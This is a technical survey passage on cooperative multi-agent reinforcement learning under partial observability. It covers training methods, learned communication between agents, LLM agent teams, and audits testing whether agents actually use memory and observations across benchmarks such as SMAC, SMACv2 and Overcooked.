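AERIAL, a method by Phan and colleagues, keeps QMIX's structure but replaces the environment state used in training with the memory vectors of all the agents. An attention layer first combines the vectors, because the agents' observations are usually related. The mixing network then uses only information in the agents' memories. Because AERIAL needs no record of the true state, it would also suit a laboratory that can log its robots' networks but can't measure everything around the robots. Each agent still uses only its own network at execution.

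In a four-step tiger game where the best possible average return is 4.8, AERIAL averaged about 0. Without the attention layer, it averaged about −8, the same as agents that always listen. QMIX, MAPPO and the other state-based methods ended at about −15, the same as agents that immediately open the same door without listening.

The bias probably contributed to this failure, but it can't be the only cause. Lyu and colleagues trained a centralised critic on the agents' histories alone, and their agents also gave up listening and opened an agreed door. Agents with separate critics did better. Lyu and colleagues blame the noisier updates from the centralised critic, which make it hard for two agents whose policies are changing to open the same door.

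Phan and colleagues then built MessySMAC, a harder version of the StarCraft benchmark. It reverses the sign of an observation's measured values with a set probability, which was 15 per cent in the main test. It also starts each episode with ten random steps, so the agents begin in varied positions and may already be under attack. AERIAL had the highest win rate, averaged over 20 runs, on all six maps after two million training steps. Its average win rate was also the highest at every level of noise and every number of random steps they tried. On the original maps it was only competitive, as expected if the state-based methods' weakness matters mainly when observations are unreliable.

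The comparison is somewhat unfair to MAPPO, because MAPPO can't reuse old data as QMIX does and two million steps is a short training run for it. On one original map, it won 69 per cent of games in this study but 97 per cent in the longer runs by Yu and colleagues.

Phan and colleagues also tested the remedy that Lyu and colleagues recommended, giving QMIX's mixing network the raw joint history together with the state. This version did worst on every MessySMAC map and no better than the state-based methods in the tiger game. The result doesn't strictly contradict the proof, because the proof covers actor–critic methods and the experiment used QMIX. Raw history is also harder to learn from than memory vectors that the agents' networks have already compressed. Lyu and colleagues still recommended history and state in 2024, but the five designs they compared don't include AERIAL. For a task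 with noisy sensors, I would test both AERIAL and the combination of history and state.

### The measured price of decentralisation

None of these results shows how far the trained teams are from the best possible performance. Bhustali and colleagues measured that gap in 2026 on maintenance problems small enough for a near-optimal planner. Each of four agents looks after one component, which can be undamaged, badly damaged or failed. At each step an agent does nothing, inspects its component or repairs it. Inspections are unreliable, and repairs cost between 30 and 90. The system works as long as at least k of the four components work, and a system failure costs three times as much as repairing all four.

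The reference is SARSOP, a planner for single-agent POMDPs that controls all four components at once. Bhustali and colleagues define the price of decentralisation as a team's extra cost relative to SARSOP's. The agents know T and O for their own components, so their input is an exact belief about the damage, and the training methods don't have to learn a memory. The table shows the extra cost for the best of ten training runs, calculated from the costs they report:

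| Method | k = 4 | k = 3 | k = 2 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARSOP's cost | 747.5 | 303.9 | 138.6 | 50.4 |
| Shared information, separate actions (DCMAC) | 0.3% | 2.4% | 4.2% | 6.8% |
| Centralised critic (IACC) | 0.2% | 2.2% | 5.6% | 6.3% |
| Centralised critic (MAPPO) | 0.1% | 2.1% | 6.8% | 7.4% |
| Separate critics (IPPO) | 0.2% | 2.2% | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| Separate critics (IAC) | 1.2% | 2.8% | 5.8% | 14.9% |
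| QMIX | 0.0% | 1.7% | 4.1% | 12.5% |
| VDN | −0.1% | 1.8% | 7.5% | 15.4% |
| Average of the seven methods | 0.3% | 2.2% | 5.6% | 10.3% |

The relative loss grows with redundancy. If all four components have to work, each agent should keep its own in good condition, but if one is enough, the agents have to decide who will do the repairs. The percentages exaggerate the trend, though, because SARSOP's cost falls from 748 to 50 as redundancy grows. In absolute terms, the average loss is about 2.0 at k = 4, 6.6 at k = 3, 7.8 at k = 2 and 5.2 at k = 1.

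Value factorisation handles redundancy particularly badly. Suppose two components have both failed, one working component is enough, repairs cost 50 and 30, and leaving both broken costs 240. The best plan is to make only the cheaper repair. VDN fits a sum of per-agent values to the four outcomes, so it in effect judges each agent's action by its average over the partner's two actions. The first agent averages −65 for repairing and −135 for doing nothing, and the second averages −55 and −145. Both agents therefore repair, at a cost of 80 instead of 30.

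Teams trained with a centralised critic found a neater solution at k = 1. In the best IACC policy, two agents repair their components every five steps at staggered times, while the other two let theirs fail. The agents have no clock and send no messages, but without inspections, an agent's belief about its component changes in a fixed way after each repair, so the agent can use that belief to time the next one.

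Missing information probably doesn't explain most of the loss. In DCMAC, every agent sees the beliefs about all four components even at execution, and the only thing the agents do separately is choose actions. They could in principle copy SARSOP's policy exactly, yet they lost 6.8 per cent at k = 1, slightly more than the IACC agents that saw only their own components. Learners that chose all four actions jointly lost about 1 per cent.

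Separate learning can fail even when nothing is hidden. In a game from Sinha and colleagues, two agents end up with 2 points instead of 6. A centralised critic can correctly predict the reward for every joint action and still not help, because each actor's update averages over its partner's actions. Lyu and colleagues prove that, once the critics are accurate, centralised and separate history-based critics give the same updates on average.

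The size of the loss in larger systems is unknown because no near-optimal reference is available. But the trained teams beat a tuned schedule of inspections and repairs at every level of redundancy. At k = 1, that schedule cost 39 per cent more than SARSOP's policy.

### What better training cannot supply

Better algorithms may reduce the losses that come from learning, but they can't give an agent information it lacks when it acts. Lyu and colleagues describe a game in which two agents each see a random bit and must guess the other's bit. They earn 10 if both are right, lose 10 if both are wrong and otherwise get 0. A critic that sees both bits can score every guess perfectly, but no pair of policies averages more than 0.

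The tiger problem shows a milder form of the same limit. The best three-step policy earns about 5.2 when each agent relies on its own two sounds. If the agents could pool all four sounds before the last step, then open the door most sounds favoured or listen again after a tie, they would earn about 13.0. No critic can close this gap of almost eight points, because it depends on what the agents know at execution, and they would have to exchange messages to know more.

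## Letting the agents communicate

In the three-step tiger problem, the agents gain almost eight points by pooling the sounds they hear, but this assumes a perfect channel. On a real channel, sending a message may carry a penalty, messages may be limited in length, delayed or lost, and the agents may not agree on what the messages mean.

### When messages are free

Suppose each tiger agent instantly tells the other what it heard, without error. If both heard "left", they are 97 per cent sure where the tiger is after listening once, instead of 85 per cent, and both know that they will open the same door. In a two-step game, they can listen once, then open a door if they heard the same sound and listen again if not, which earns about 10.8 on average. Without messages, the best they can do is listen twice and lose 4.

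Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, prove that when messages are free, no team can do better than by sending every observation. Take any team whose agents say less than this, or even lie. Agents that share everything can work out what each member of that team would have known and copy its actions, so they earn at least as much. The designer then has to find only one policy over the pooled observations, which is a single-agent problem. This changes the complexity of finding the best joint policy over a finite horizon:

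| What the agents observe | No messages, or messages with a cost | Free messages |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the whole state | P-complete | P-complete |
| Pooled observations determine the state | NEXP-complete | P-complete |
| Pooled observations leave some doubt | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| No agent observes anything | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Messages make no difference when every agent sees the state or none sees anything, because the agents have nothing to tell each other. In the other cases, a penalty for each message makes the problem as hard as it is without communication, because a general method must also handle penalties so high that the agents never send any.

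Even a P-complete problem can be too large to solve, because the computation is polynomial in the number of states, and ten robots on the 20 by 20 grid have 10²⁶ states. Pynadath and Tambe also assume that every message arrives instantly and intact, and that all the agents know this.

### Paying for messages

If sending a message reduces the team's reward, the team has to decide which messages are worth sending. In the two-step tiger game, one agent could report which door it heard the tiger behind, and both could then open the other door. The expected reward is 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 50 − 2 = 7.5, which is 11.5 points more than with silence. A reply from the other agent adds only 3.3 points. If each message reduces the reward by 5 points, the team should send only the first.

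The team can do better still if the second agent replies only when it heard something different from what the first agent reported, which happens 25.5 per cent of the time. The first agent then treats silence as agreement. The team earns the full 10.8 points before deductions for messages and sends 1.255 messages on average. This leaves about 4.5 points, compared with 2.5 if it always sends one message and 0.8 if it always sends two.

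STEAM, an older system that Pynadath and Tambe analyse, uses a simple rule to decide whether an agent should announce that the team has reached its goal. The agent speaks if

τ × C_mt > C_c

where τ is the probability that some teammates haven't noticed, C_mt is the cost of letting them carry on, and C_c is the cost of the message. With a 30 per cent chance of wasting 20 points, a 5-point message is worth sending. Pynadath and Tambe show that this rule often leads to too many messages. Their own rule compares the expected reward with and without the announcement, but it has to consider every sequence of states and observations. With two states, four joint observations and ten steps, that is 8¹⁰, or about a billion sequences.

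The number of messages also grows quickly with the size of the team. If each of n agents sends a separate message to every other, they send n(n − 1) per step, which is 90 for ten agents and 9,900 for a hundred. With 64 four-byte numbers in each message, a hundred agents would send about 2.5 megabytes per step. A radio broadcast reduces this to one transmission per agent, but each agent still has to process a message from every other agent.

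### Learning what to send

The agents can learn what their messages mean while they learn to act. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016) compares two ways of doing this. In RIAL, sending a message is just another action, and the sender learns from the reward alone. After a failure, the sender has no direct way to find out whether it chose the wrong message or the receiver misread it. In DIAL, training connects the agents' networks directly:

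1. The sender's network outputs a number m along with the values of its ordinary actions.
2. The program adds random noise to m, converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, and passes it to the receiver's network.
3. The receiver acts, and the program calculates the error in its predicted reward.
4. Backpropagation traces this error through the receiver's network to the message, and from there into the sender's network. The sender therefore learns in which direction to change m.

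At execution, the message becomes a single bit, which is 1 if m is positive and 0 otherwise. *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the details of this conversion. The noise prepares the agents for it by making weak signals unreliable, so the sender learns to keep m far from zero. With a standard deviation of 2, the noise changes the sign of the message 46 per cent of the time when m is 0.2, but only 0.1 per cent of the time when m is 6.

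*Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016) presents CommNet, in which agents send each other vectors without converting them to bits. As *Scalability of Message Encoding Techniques for Continuous Communication* (2023) describes it, each agent encodes its observation as a vector, shares it, and combines it with a summary of the vectors it receives. The agents can repeat this exchange before they choose actions. In the original design, the summary is a plain average. If one robot in a hundred sees a fire, its message has a weight of only 1/99 in the average each other robot receives, although the sender could learn to compensate by sending larger numbers.

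*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) points out that a continuous channel effectively turns the team into one large network. This makes training easier, but the training procedure needs access to every agent's network, which it would rarely have if the agents came from different companies.

### Choosing whom to hear and when to speak

*TarMAC* (2018) replaces the average with attention. Each message has two parts, a signature k, which indicates what kind of message it is, and a value v, which holds the content. The receiver computes a query q from its own situation and gives the message from agent i the weight

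wᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

where d is the length of the signature. The receiver then adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight. If one message scores 3 before the exponential and two others score 0, the weights are 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. A robot near a junction can therefore concentrate on robots approaching the same junction.

Selecting messages on arrival doesn't save bandwidth, since every agent still broadcasts. To send less, agents must decide whether to communicate before they transmit. *Network Topology and Information Efficiency of Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes G2ANet, which first determines whether two agents should interact and then weights the remaining messages. According to *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022), other methods learn a graph of who may talk to whom.

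IC3Net, from *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (2018), gives each agent a gate that either sends or blocks its messages. Backpropagation can't pass through this binary choice, so IC3Net trains the gate by trial and error from the reward and trains the messages by backpropagation. Each agent also has its own reward. In competitive tasks, agents learned to stop communicating when it no longer benefited them.

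In *Decoupling Communication from Policy*, Canesse, Goupil and colleagues (2026) found that the gate stayed open in all their cooperative tests. This fits Pynadath and Tambe's theorem that an agent in a fully cooperative task gains nothing by staying silent if messages are free. A designer who wants agents to send fewer messages has to penalize messages in the reward or set a hard limit on them.

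*When to Communicate* (2026) criticises IC3Net's gate for having no explicit measure of uncertainty, and proposes one based on how much the agents' beliefs differ. That would make the decision to communicate easier to inspect. However, an agent can't see its partner's belief and would have to estimate it. A large difference is also worth a message only if the message could change what an agent does.

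### Narrow, late and unreliable channels

To compare methods fairly, Canesse and colleagues give each agent the same budget β:

σ × k × d ≤ β

Here σ is the fraction of the team that receives the agent's messages, k is the number of exchanges per step, and d is the number of numbers in each message. Sending 64 numbers once to everyone uses the same budget as sending 64 numbers twice to half the team.

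SLIM separates the message from the rest of the agent's network. In CommNet and IC3Net, an agent's policy uses the same vector that the agent sends, so cutting the message to one number leaves the policy with one number too. SLIM compresses a copy of the vector for transmission and keeps the full version for the policy. In tasks where past messages may still matter, it also stores all of them and applies attention to them.

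The comparison used three main tasks. Predators search for a prey that doesn't move, cars cross a junction without seeing each other, and agents steer to separate goals without colliding. With a budget of 64, the averages over four training runs were:

| Task | CommNet | IC3Net | TarMAC | CommFormer | SLIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators, easy (steps, lower is better) | 5.68 | 6.10 | 6.18 | 5.00 | 4.97 |
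| Predators, medium (steps) | 24.78 | 20.14 | 17.86 | 14.06 | 12.57 |
| Junction, easy (success) | 31.2% | 85.8% | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99.3% |
| Junction, medium (success) | 77.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% | 96.0% | 97.2% |
| Steering to goals (reward) | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.64 | failed to learn | 0.81 |

CommFormer uses a transformer to combine messages. It nearly matched SLIM on three of the tasks at this budget, but fell behind as the budget shrank. SLIM's performance dropped only slightly, even with one number per message. With 20 agents steering to goals, SLIM scored 0.95 and TarMAC scored 0.02. TarMAC also has a separate path for messages, but the messages arrive one step late, which may matter a lot when agents move fast.

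A budget of one number still allows four billion different messages if the number has 32 bits. Canesse and colleagues count numbers rather than bits, and leave out delay and lost messages. *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) reduces the bits directly by replacing each message with an entry from a learned list. A list of 256 entries needs only eight bits per message. Combined with a gate, this method cut bandwidth by 71.4 per cent, and the team performed 181.8 per cent better than one without communication. The improvement is so large partly because a team without communication does badly on tasks that need coordination.

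Canesse and colleagues trained a new team for each budget, but the bandwidth of a real link can change from one minute to the next. Vindbjerg, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth*, study messages that the channel may cut off at any point. Their agents generate each message piece by piece, and training rewards them for making the first part useful on its own. On a task where agents inspect objects and map their surroundings, this made performance more reliable at the tightest bandwidth limits. With more bandwidth, the average reward was competitive with other methods but not clearly better.

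Late messages can still help. Suppose the tiger agents learn each other's sounds one step late in the three-step game. They listen twice, and by the last step each knows what both heard on the first. If those two sounds agree, both agents open the opposite door. Otherwise they listen again. This earns −4 + 0.745 × 17.9 − 0.255 × 2, or about 8.8, which keeps nearly half of the gain from instant messages.

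*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) reviews several ways to handle lost or delayed messages. Message-Dropout randomly deletes messages during training so that the policy learns to manage without them. TMC stores recent messages and reuses them when new ones don't arrive. DACOM learns how long to wait for a delayed message before acting. According to the paper, most of these methods suit only particular kinds of channel.

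### Planning around an intermittent channel

A channel's quality can depend on what the agents do. For example, a robot may have to leave a tunnel before it can transmit. Al-Husseini and colleagues include this dependence in their semi-decentralised model. Each agent has a timer for how long it must wait before sharing its history. When the timer reaches zero, the agent adds its history to a common record and follows a joint policy based on that record. Otherwise it follows its own policy. The timer can depend on the environment state and the agents' actions, so the planner can send agents somewhere specifically to communicate.

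Finding the best policy is still NEXP-complete in general, because a team that never gets to share is one case of the model. The planner, RS-SDA*, searches through partly completed policies:

1. It takes the partial policy with the highest estimated reward and fills in one more decision. This is either one agent's action after a private history or the whole team's action after a shared one.
2. It estimates the most that each resulting policy could earn, taking into account how likely the agents are to share. The estimate may be too high but never too low.
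3. It merges histories that it can prove are equivalent. Two shared histories are equivalent if they lead to the same joint belief.
4. It stops when the policy with the highest estimate is complete, since no other policy can then do better.

Filling in one decision at a time keeps the search manageable. At the third step of the tiger problem, when the agents share nothing, the planner chooses among three actions at a time instead of comparing all 6,561 pairs of rules.

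Al-Husseini and colleagues compared teams that never share, sometimes share and always share. In their version of the tiger problem, which has less reliable sounds, agents have a 75 per cent chance of sharing when both listen. The last column is calculated from their results:

| Problem | Never | Sometimes | Always | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, 10 steps | 15.18 | 34.72 | 60.51 | 43% |
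| Fire fighting, 5 steps | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 | 0% |
| Box pushing, 5 steps | 107.73 | 109.09 | 109.09 | 100% |
| Mars rovers, sharing near drill sites, 6 steps | 18.62 | 20.06 | 20.07 | 99.6% |
| Mars rovers, sharing near survey sites, 6 steps | 18.62 | 18.62 | 20.07 | 0% |
| Medical evacuation, 7 steps | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 | 92% |

The Mars results show that where agents can talk may matter more than how often. Drilling takes both rovers at once, so sharing near a drill site helps them coordinate. A single rover can survey a site, and sharing at survey sites added nothing over six steps. In the evacuation, the aircraft and the boat can share when one has reached the patient or the hospital and the other is one cell away. They need the information most at that point, because picking up or delivering the patient without the other incurs a 6-point penalty.

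Occasional sharing can also make planning faster. The ten-step tiger problem took 271 seconds without sharing and less than a second with it, because a shared history reduces to a single belief. The method is still limited to small problems. The evacuation problem has only 512 states, yet at eight steps the planner ran out of its 16 gigabytes of memory. The method also requires the probability that the channel will work in each situation as an input.

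### Signalling through actions

Agents can communicate without a channel if they see each other act. Zhou and colleagues give the example of three agents in parallel lanes with a target at the far end of one lane. Only the middle agent knows which lane, and every move uses fuel. The middle agent signals the lane with two actions. Right then left means the top lane, right twice means the middle lane, and right then a pause means the bottom lane. The other two agents save fuel by waiting for the signal, but all three need memory because a single move isn't enough to identify the lane.

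Learning such a code is difficult, since a signal has no value until the partner understands it. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions*, address this with policy-belief learning, a method they first presented in 2018. It alternates between two stages. In one, a belief network learns from self-play to predict a player's private information from its actions. In the other, the belief network stays fixed while the policy learns from the reward

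r = r_e + α r_c

where r_e is the ordinary reward and α sets the weight of a bonus for being informative. If x is the player's private information, the bonus is

r_c = log b_new(x) − log b_best(x)

Here b_new(x) is the probability the partner gives to the truth after seeing the action, and b_best(x) is the highest probability it gave before. If an action raises the probability from a previous high of 0.5 to 1, the bonus is log 2, or about 0.69. A player can't collect the bonus repeatedly by confusing its partner and then correcting the mistake, because the bonus is measured from the partner's best earlier belief.

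On a small card game, the method did about as well as the Bayesian Action Decoder. Tian and colleagues then tested it on bridge bidding, in which partners use bids to describe their hands. The opponents always passed. Across 30,000 test deals, it beat a version without the bonus and a version that trained the belief network only once. One opening bid came to mean at least 4.5 points in spades and fewer in every other suit, counting an ace as 4, a king as 3, a queen as 2 and a jack as 1.

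In another test, a guide knew which of three landmarks was the goal, but the reward depended only on a listener's distance from it. A guide trained with the bonus moved to the goal, and the listener followed. Without the bonus, the listener ignored the guide and went to the middle of the landmarks. The guide could not access the listener's belief network, so it used its own instead. This works if the two networks produce similar beliefs, and Tian and colleagues left partners that reason differently to future work.

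### Testing whether communication works

A team can send messages that have no effect on what it does. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes positive signalling, where messages depend on what the sender knows or does, from positive listening, where they affect the receiver's behaviour. Zhou and colleagues cite a study that found signalling without listening. To test for signalling, a designer can train a small network to predict the sender's observation from its message. To test for listening, the designer can replace messages with ones from other episodes and see whether the receiver's actions change. (The next section applies tests of this kind to a speaker and a listener.)

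A correlation between messages and the receiver's actions doesn't prove that the receiver uses the messages, because both agents may be reacting to the same thing. Zhou and colleagues also warn that agents may get information from each other's movements. If the reward hardly falls when the designer scrambles the messages, the designer can hide the agents from each other to test whether they were signalling through their actions.

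Messages that work within a team can fail with other partners. Suppose two teams of tiger agents have learned opposite codes, so that 1 means "left" in one team and "right" in the other. If an agent from each team plays the two-step game, both think they disagree when they agree, so they listen again. When they disagree, both think they agree, so they open different doors. Their average is −2 − 0.745 × 2 − 0.255 × 100, or about −29, well below the −4 they would get by ignoring messages. Pairing agents from separate training runs reveals this problem, as it did in Hanabi. If the agents will meet unfamiliar partners, the designer should set the meaning of the messages in advance.

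Treating silence as agreement is risky when messages can get lost. In the earlier scheme, the second agent replies only if it disagrees. If its reply is lost, the first agent opens a door while the second listens, which scores −46 instead of the −2 they would get if both listened. Losing one reply in ten lowers the team's average by 1.1 points. Before deployment, a designer should test the team with messages dropped, delayed and shortened at the rates expected in practice, and compare the results with those of a team trained without communication to see whether the channel still helps.

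### Language-model teams

Agents built on language models avoid the problem of private codes by writing to each other in ordinary language. *When LLM Agent Teams Fail at Topological Spatial Reasoning Under Partial Observability* (Gama, Diguet and Ranasinghe, 2026) tested whether such teams could find and defuse bombs in a building. Three agents moved between rooms and wrote to a public chat, which delivered every message. Each agent received the full map as text at every turn, but could inspect a bomb only from the same room. Each also kept a written summary of its position, the known bombs and where its teammates probably were.

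The teams using o4-mini as their language model earned the maximum of 90 points on maps of up to 16 rooms, 83 points on a map of 53 rooms and 20 on one of 100. Teams using o3-mini dropped from 90 points with 5 rooms to 63 with 53. With Llama-3.1-70B, the score fell from 80 to 7, and only 13 per cent of its actions on the larger map were valid. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do much better.

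Gama and colleagues mainly blame the difficulty of planning routes from a long text description, but their experiment can't separate this from poor coordination because they changed only the size of the map, not the chat or what the agents could see. Larger maps also involve longer journeys, but every game ended after 100 rounds, and they don't report the score perfect play would have earned in that time. A useful comparison would be one language model that controls all three agents and sees everything they see. If it fails on the same maps, better communication won't solve the problem.

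## Checking that agents use what they remember

Scrambling a team's messages shows whether the team needs them. Memory needs a similar test, because agents can score well on a task with hidden information without remembering anything, and sometimes without observing anything.

### Winning battles blind

Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, demonstrated this on SMAC, the original benchmark of StarCraft battles. They used MAPPO and QMIX to train teams in which each agent knew only its own identity and the number of steps since the battle began. Training still used the full environment state, but during a battle the agents saw neither friends nor enemies. On at least four of the 14 maps, blind MAPPO teams won as often as teams with normal observations. On several others, blind teams won less often but still did well. There were only four maps where neither algorithm learned a good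 policy without observations.

SMAC has little randomness. Each battle starts with the same units in the same places, and the same actions lead to much the same results. A team can therefore learn one sequence of actions and repeat it, which is called an open-loop policy. Such a team doesn't use its observations, so hiding information from it makes no difference.

SMACv2, the replacement benchmark, draws each team's units and starting positions at random and gives each type of unit its own sight and attack range. Open-loop policies failed on every map. MessySMAC, described earlier, also varies the start of each battle.

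Random starts force agents to observe their surroundings, but agents may still not need to consider what their partners see. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability meaningful only if one agent sees something that another needs and can neither see nor infer. This is rare in SMAC, where units start close together and see further than they can shoot. A harder version of SMACv2 makes it common by letting only the first agent to spot an enemy see that enemy for the rest of the battle. With six agents against five enemies, QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some maps when every agent could see the enemies in its range. Under the restriction, they struggled to reach even modest win rates.

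### The Prediction Game

In 2025, Tessera and colleagues designed a game that seems impossible to play well without paying attention to the other agents. At each step of the Prediction Game, each of four agents sees its two neighbours' previous actions, then chooses an action and predicts what the other three will choose. The team's reward depends on how accurate the predictions are.

The agents trained together, using either recurrent or reactive policies. Some were also blind, which here means that they received no input at all, not even the step number or their own past actions. The table shows the average scores over ten seeds:

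| Team | Recurrent | Reactive | Recurrent, blind | Reactive, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four agents that trained together | 9.97 | 9.59 | 8.94 | 9.23 |
| Two replaced by fixed-policy partners | 4.80 | 4.04 | 4.57 | 4.62 |

A blind reactive agent gets the same empty input at every step, so it can't adjust to anything. But if each agent always picks the same action, the others can learn that action during training, and the agents don't need to observe each other. The agents that could see also relied mostly on such conventions. Their actions depended only weakly on their observations and memory vectors.

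The second row shows that these conventions are brittle. When partners with fixed policies replaced two of the four agents, every kind of team lost about half its score. The remaining agents could see what some of the new partners were doing but did no better than the blind ones, because they had never learned to use this information.

An agent that has learned to watch the fixed partners can predict them easily. Each partner repeats an action for a set number of steps, then moves on to the next, starting each episode at a random point in this cycle. If a partner changes its action every three steps, an agent that sees only the latest action can guess that the partner will repeat it and be right two times in three. To be right every time, the agent has to remember how long the partner has been repeating that action.

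When Tessera and colleagues trained agents from scratch with such partners, the recurrent agents learned to predict them, reactive agents did worse, and blind agents failed. So the same kind of network can learn to use observations and memory, but only if there is no easier way to score well in training.

### New partners and unfamiliar situations

Agents can score poorly with new partners because they end up in unfamiliar situations, even if their conventions don't conflict. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks who can see the whole kitchen earn points by delivering soup. In one layout, agents averaged 163 points with the partner they had trained with and 59 with agents from other training runs. The researchers then trained new agents that started each episode in a situation that a pair from different runs had reached.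 These agents still trained only in self-play, so agents from different runs had no chance to agree on conventions, but they averaged 140 points with new partners and 184 with their own.

Much of the original gap therefore came from situations the agents had never seen, perhaps because a new partner took a different route around the kitchen. A toy game shows how this can happen. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses any one of several buttons. Each button has two bulbs, one for "cat" and one for "dog", so the lit bulb always shows Bob which animal she saw. But a Bob who trained with one Alice failed with another who preferred a different button, because he had never seen its bulbs light up. A Bob who trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random succeeded with every partner.

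OvercookedV2 makes coordination itself harder. Agents see only the area around them, and in some layouts only one cook can see which recipe to make. A correct delivery earns 20 points and a wrong one can lose 20. In the layout below, the informed cook can press a button that shows the recipe to its partner, but pressing it costs points:

| Training method | With own partner | With new partners |
|---|---|---|
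| Self-play | 154 | −55 |
| Self-play from varied starts | 156 | −17 |
| Other-play | 122 | 4 |
| Fictitious co-play | 64 | 46 |

Other-play relabels the ingredients at random during training so that agents can't base conventions on the labels. Fictitious co-play trains one agent with a collection of self-play agents and their earlier versions.

The self-play agents avoided the button by inventing signals, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter. New partners misread these signals, and some pairs repeatedly delivered the wrong soup. Varied starts helped much less than in the original game, so conventions were probably the main problem here. No method did well with both kinds of partner.

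### An audit of 37 scenarios

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, turned these concerns into a procedure that a designer can apply to any benchmark:

1. Train recurrent and reactive agents in matched pairs, with the same scenario, algorithm and random seed. The audit used IPPO and MAPPO, ten seeds, and settings tuned for each scenario.
2. Subtract the reactive agents' score from the recurrent agents' score in each pair, and apply a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the differences.
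3. Record what the trained agents observe and do, and calculate four measures of dependence.
4. Shuffle each agent's actions within every episode and calculate the measures again. A measure counts only if the original value is higher than the average shuffled one.

The signed-rank test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of those that favour memory. If memory made no difference, each pair would be equally likely to favour either side, and all ten pairs would favour memory only once in 1,024 tries. In the audit, memory counts as helpful if this test gives a probability below 5 per cent and the recurrent agents' actions also depend on their history.

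The four measures use conditional mutual information. I(X; Y | Z) is how much X reduces the uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows Z. Let oᵢ and aᵢ be agent i's current observation and action, and hᵢ its history up to the previous step:

- History–action relevance, I(hᵢ; aᵢ | oᵢ), is what an agent's history adds to its current observation as a predictor of its action.
- Private information flow, I(hᵢ, oᵢ; aⱼ | hⱼ, oⱼ), is what agent i's information adds to agent j's own information as a predictor of j's action.
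- Action–action coupling, I(aᵢ; aⱼ | oᵢ, oⱼ), is how closely two agents' actions at the same step are related, beyond what their observations explain.
- Directed action information, the average of I(hᵢ; aⱼ | hⱼ) over all steps, is what agent i's past adds to agent j's own past as a predictor of j's next action.

Dividing each measure by the uncertainty about the action that remains once Z is known gives a value between 0 and 1. For example, at the last step of the best three-step policy in the tiger problem, an agent that has just heard "left" opens the right door if its first sound was also "left", which happens 74.5 per cent of the time, and otherwise listens. Knowing only the latest sound leaves 0.82 bits of uncertainty about the agent's action, and knowing its history removes all of it. The history–action relevance is therefore 0.82 bits, or 1 after division.

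In practice, a recurrent agent's memory vector stands in for its history, and a window of recent steps does so for a reactive agent.

The 37 scenarios come from five families of benchmarks. MPE consists of simple two-dimensional worlds. SMAX is a faster, approximate remake of SMAC and SMACv2 that Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *JaxMARL*, built without the StarCraft engine. In MaBrax, each agent controls part of a robot's body. The others are two-player Hanabi and both versions of Overcooked. The table gives the number of scenarios that passed each test:

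| Suite | Memory helped | Private information flow | Action–action coupling | Directed action information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 of 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 of 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 of 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax | 1 of 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 0 of 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked | 0 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| OvercookedV2 | 0 of 11 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 16 of 37 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

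Memory helped in 43 per cent of the 37 scenarios, although history–action relevance exceeded its shuffled baseline in all of them. At a 5 per cent threshold, 37 tests would produce about two false positives even if memory never helped, so the true number of scenarios where it helped could be slightly lower. The MaBrax result fits what the group found in 2025, when blind agents without even a step counter earned a fair amount of reward with some of the robot bodies. A robot's joint angles and speeds usually contain most of what its controllers need.

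Within MPE, memory made the biggest difference in a task with a speaker and a listener. The speaker sees the goal but can't move, and the listener can move but learns about the goal only through a narrow message channel. Directed action information was higher here than in the other two MPE tasks, which is good evidence that the listener uses the messages. In another MPE task, where each agent sees its partner's goal and can send richer messages at every step, history–action relevance was the lowest of the three and fell during training.

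### Why memory helped on every original StarCraft-style map

Memory helped on all nine remade SMAC maps, even though Ellis and colleagues could win on many of the originals without observations. Their open-loop agents had a clock, so they could track how far they were through a fixed sequence of actions. The audit's reactive agents had observations, but Rutherford and colleagues don't list a clock among the contents of a SMAX observation. A recurrent network can count the steps, so memory could help even on a map that doesn't require agents to track anything hidden.

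The sizes of the gains are consistent with this explanation. Memory added 1.24 and 1.17 to the return on 2s3z and 3s5z, two maps where open-loop teams had matched normal ones. It added only 0.17 to 0.36 on the three maps where open-loop teams had failed. But those three maps are also harder, which may have limited the gains. Giving the reactive agents a step counter would test the explanation directly.

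In SMAC, enemies head for a fixed point and attack whatever they meet on the way, while in the remake, SMAX, they search for the agents. SMAX also uses realistic sight ranges for each unit type. These changes may give agents more reason to remember an enemy that has gone out of view. The audit can't show how much of the gain comes from remembering enemies and how much from counting steps.

### What the audit can miss

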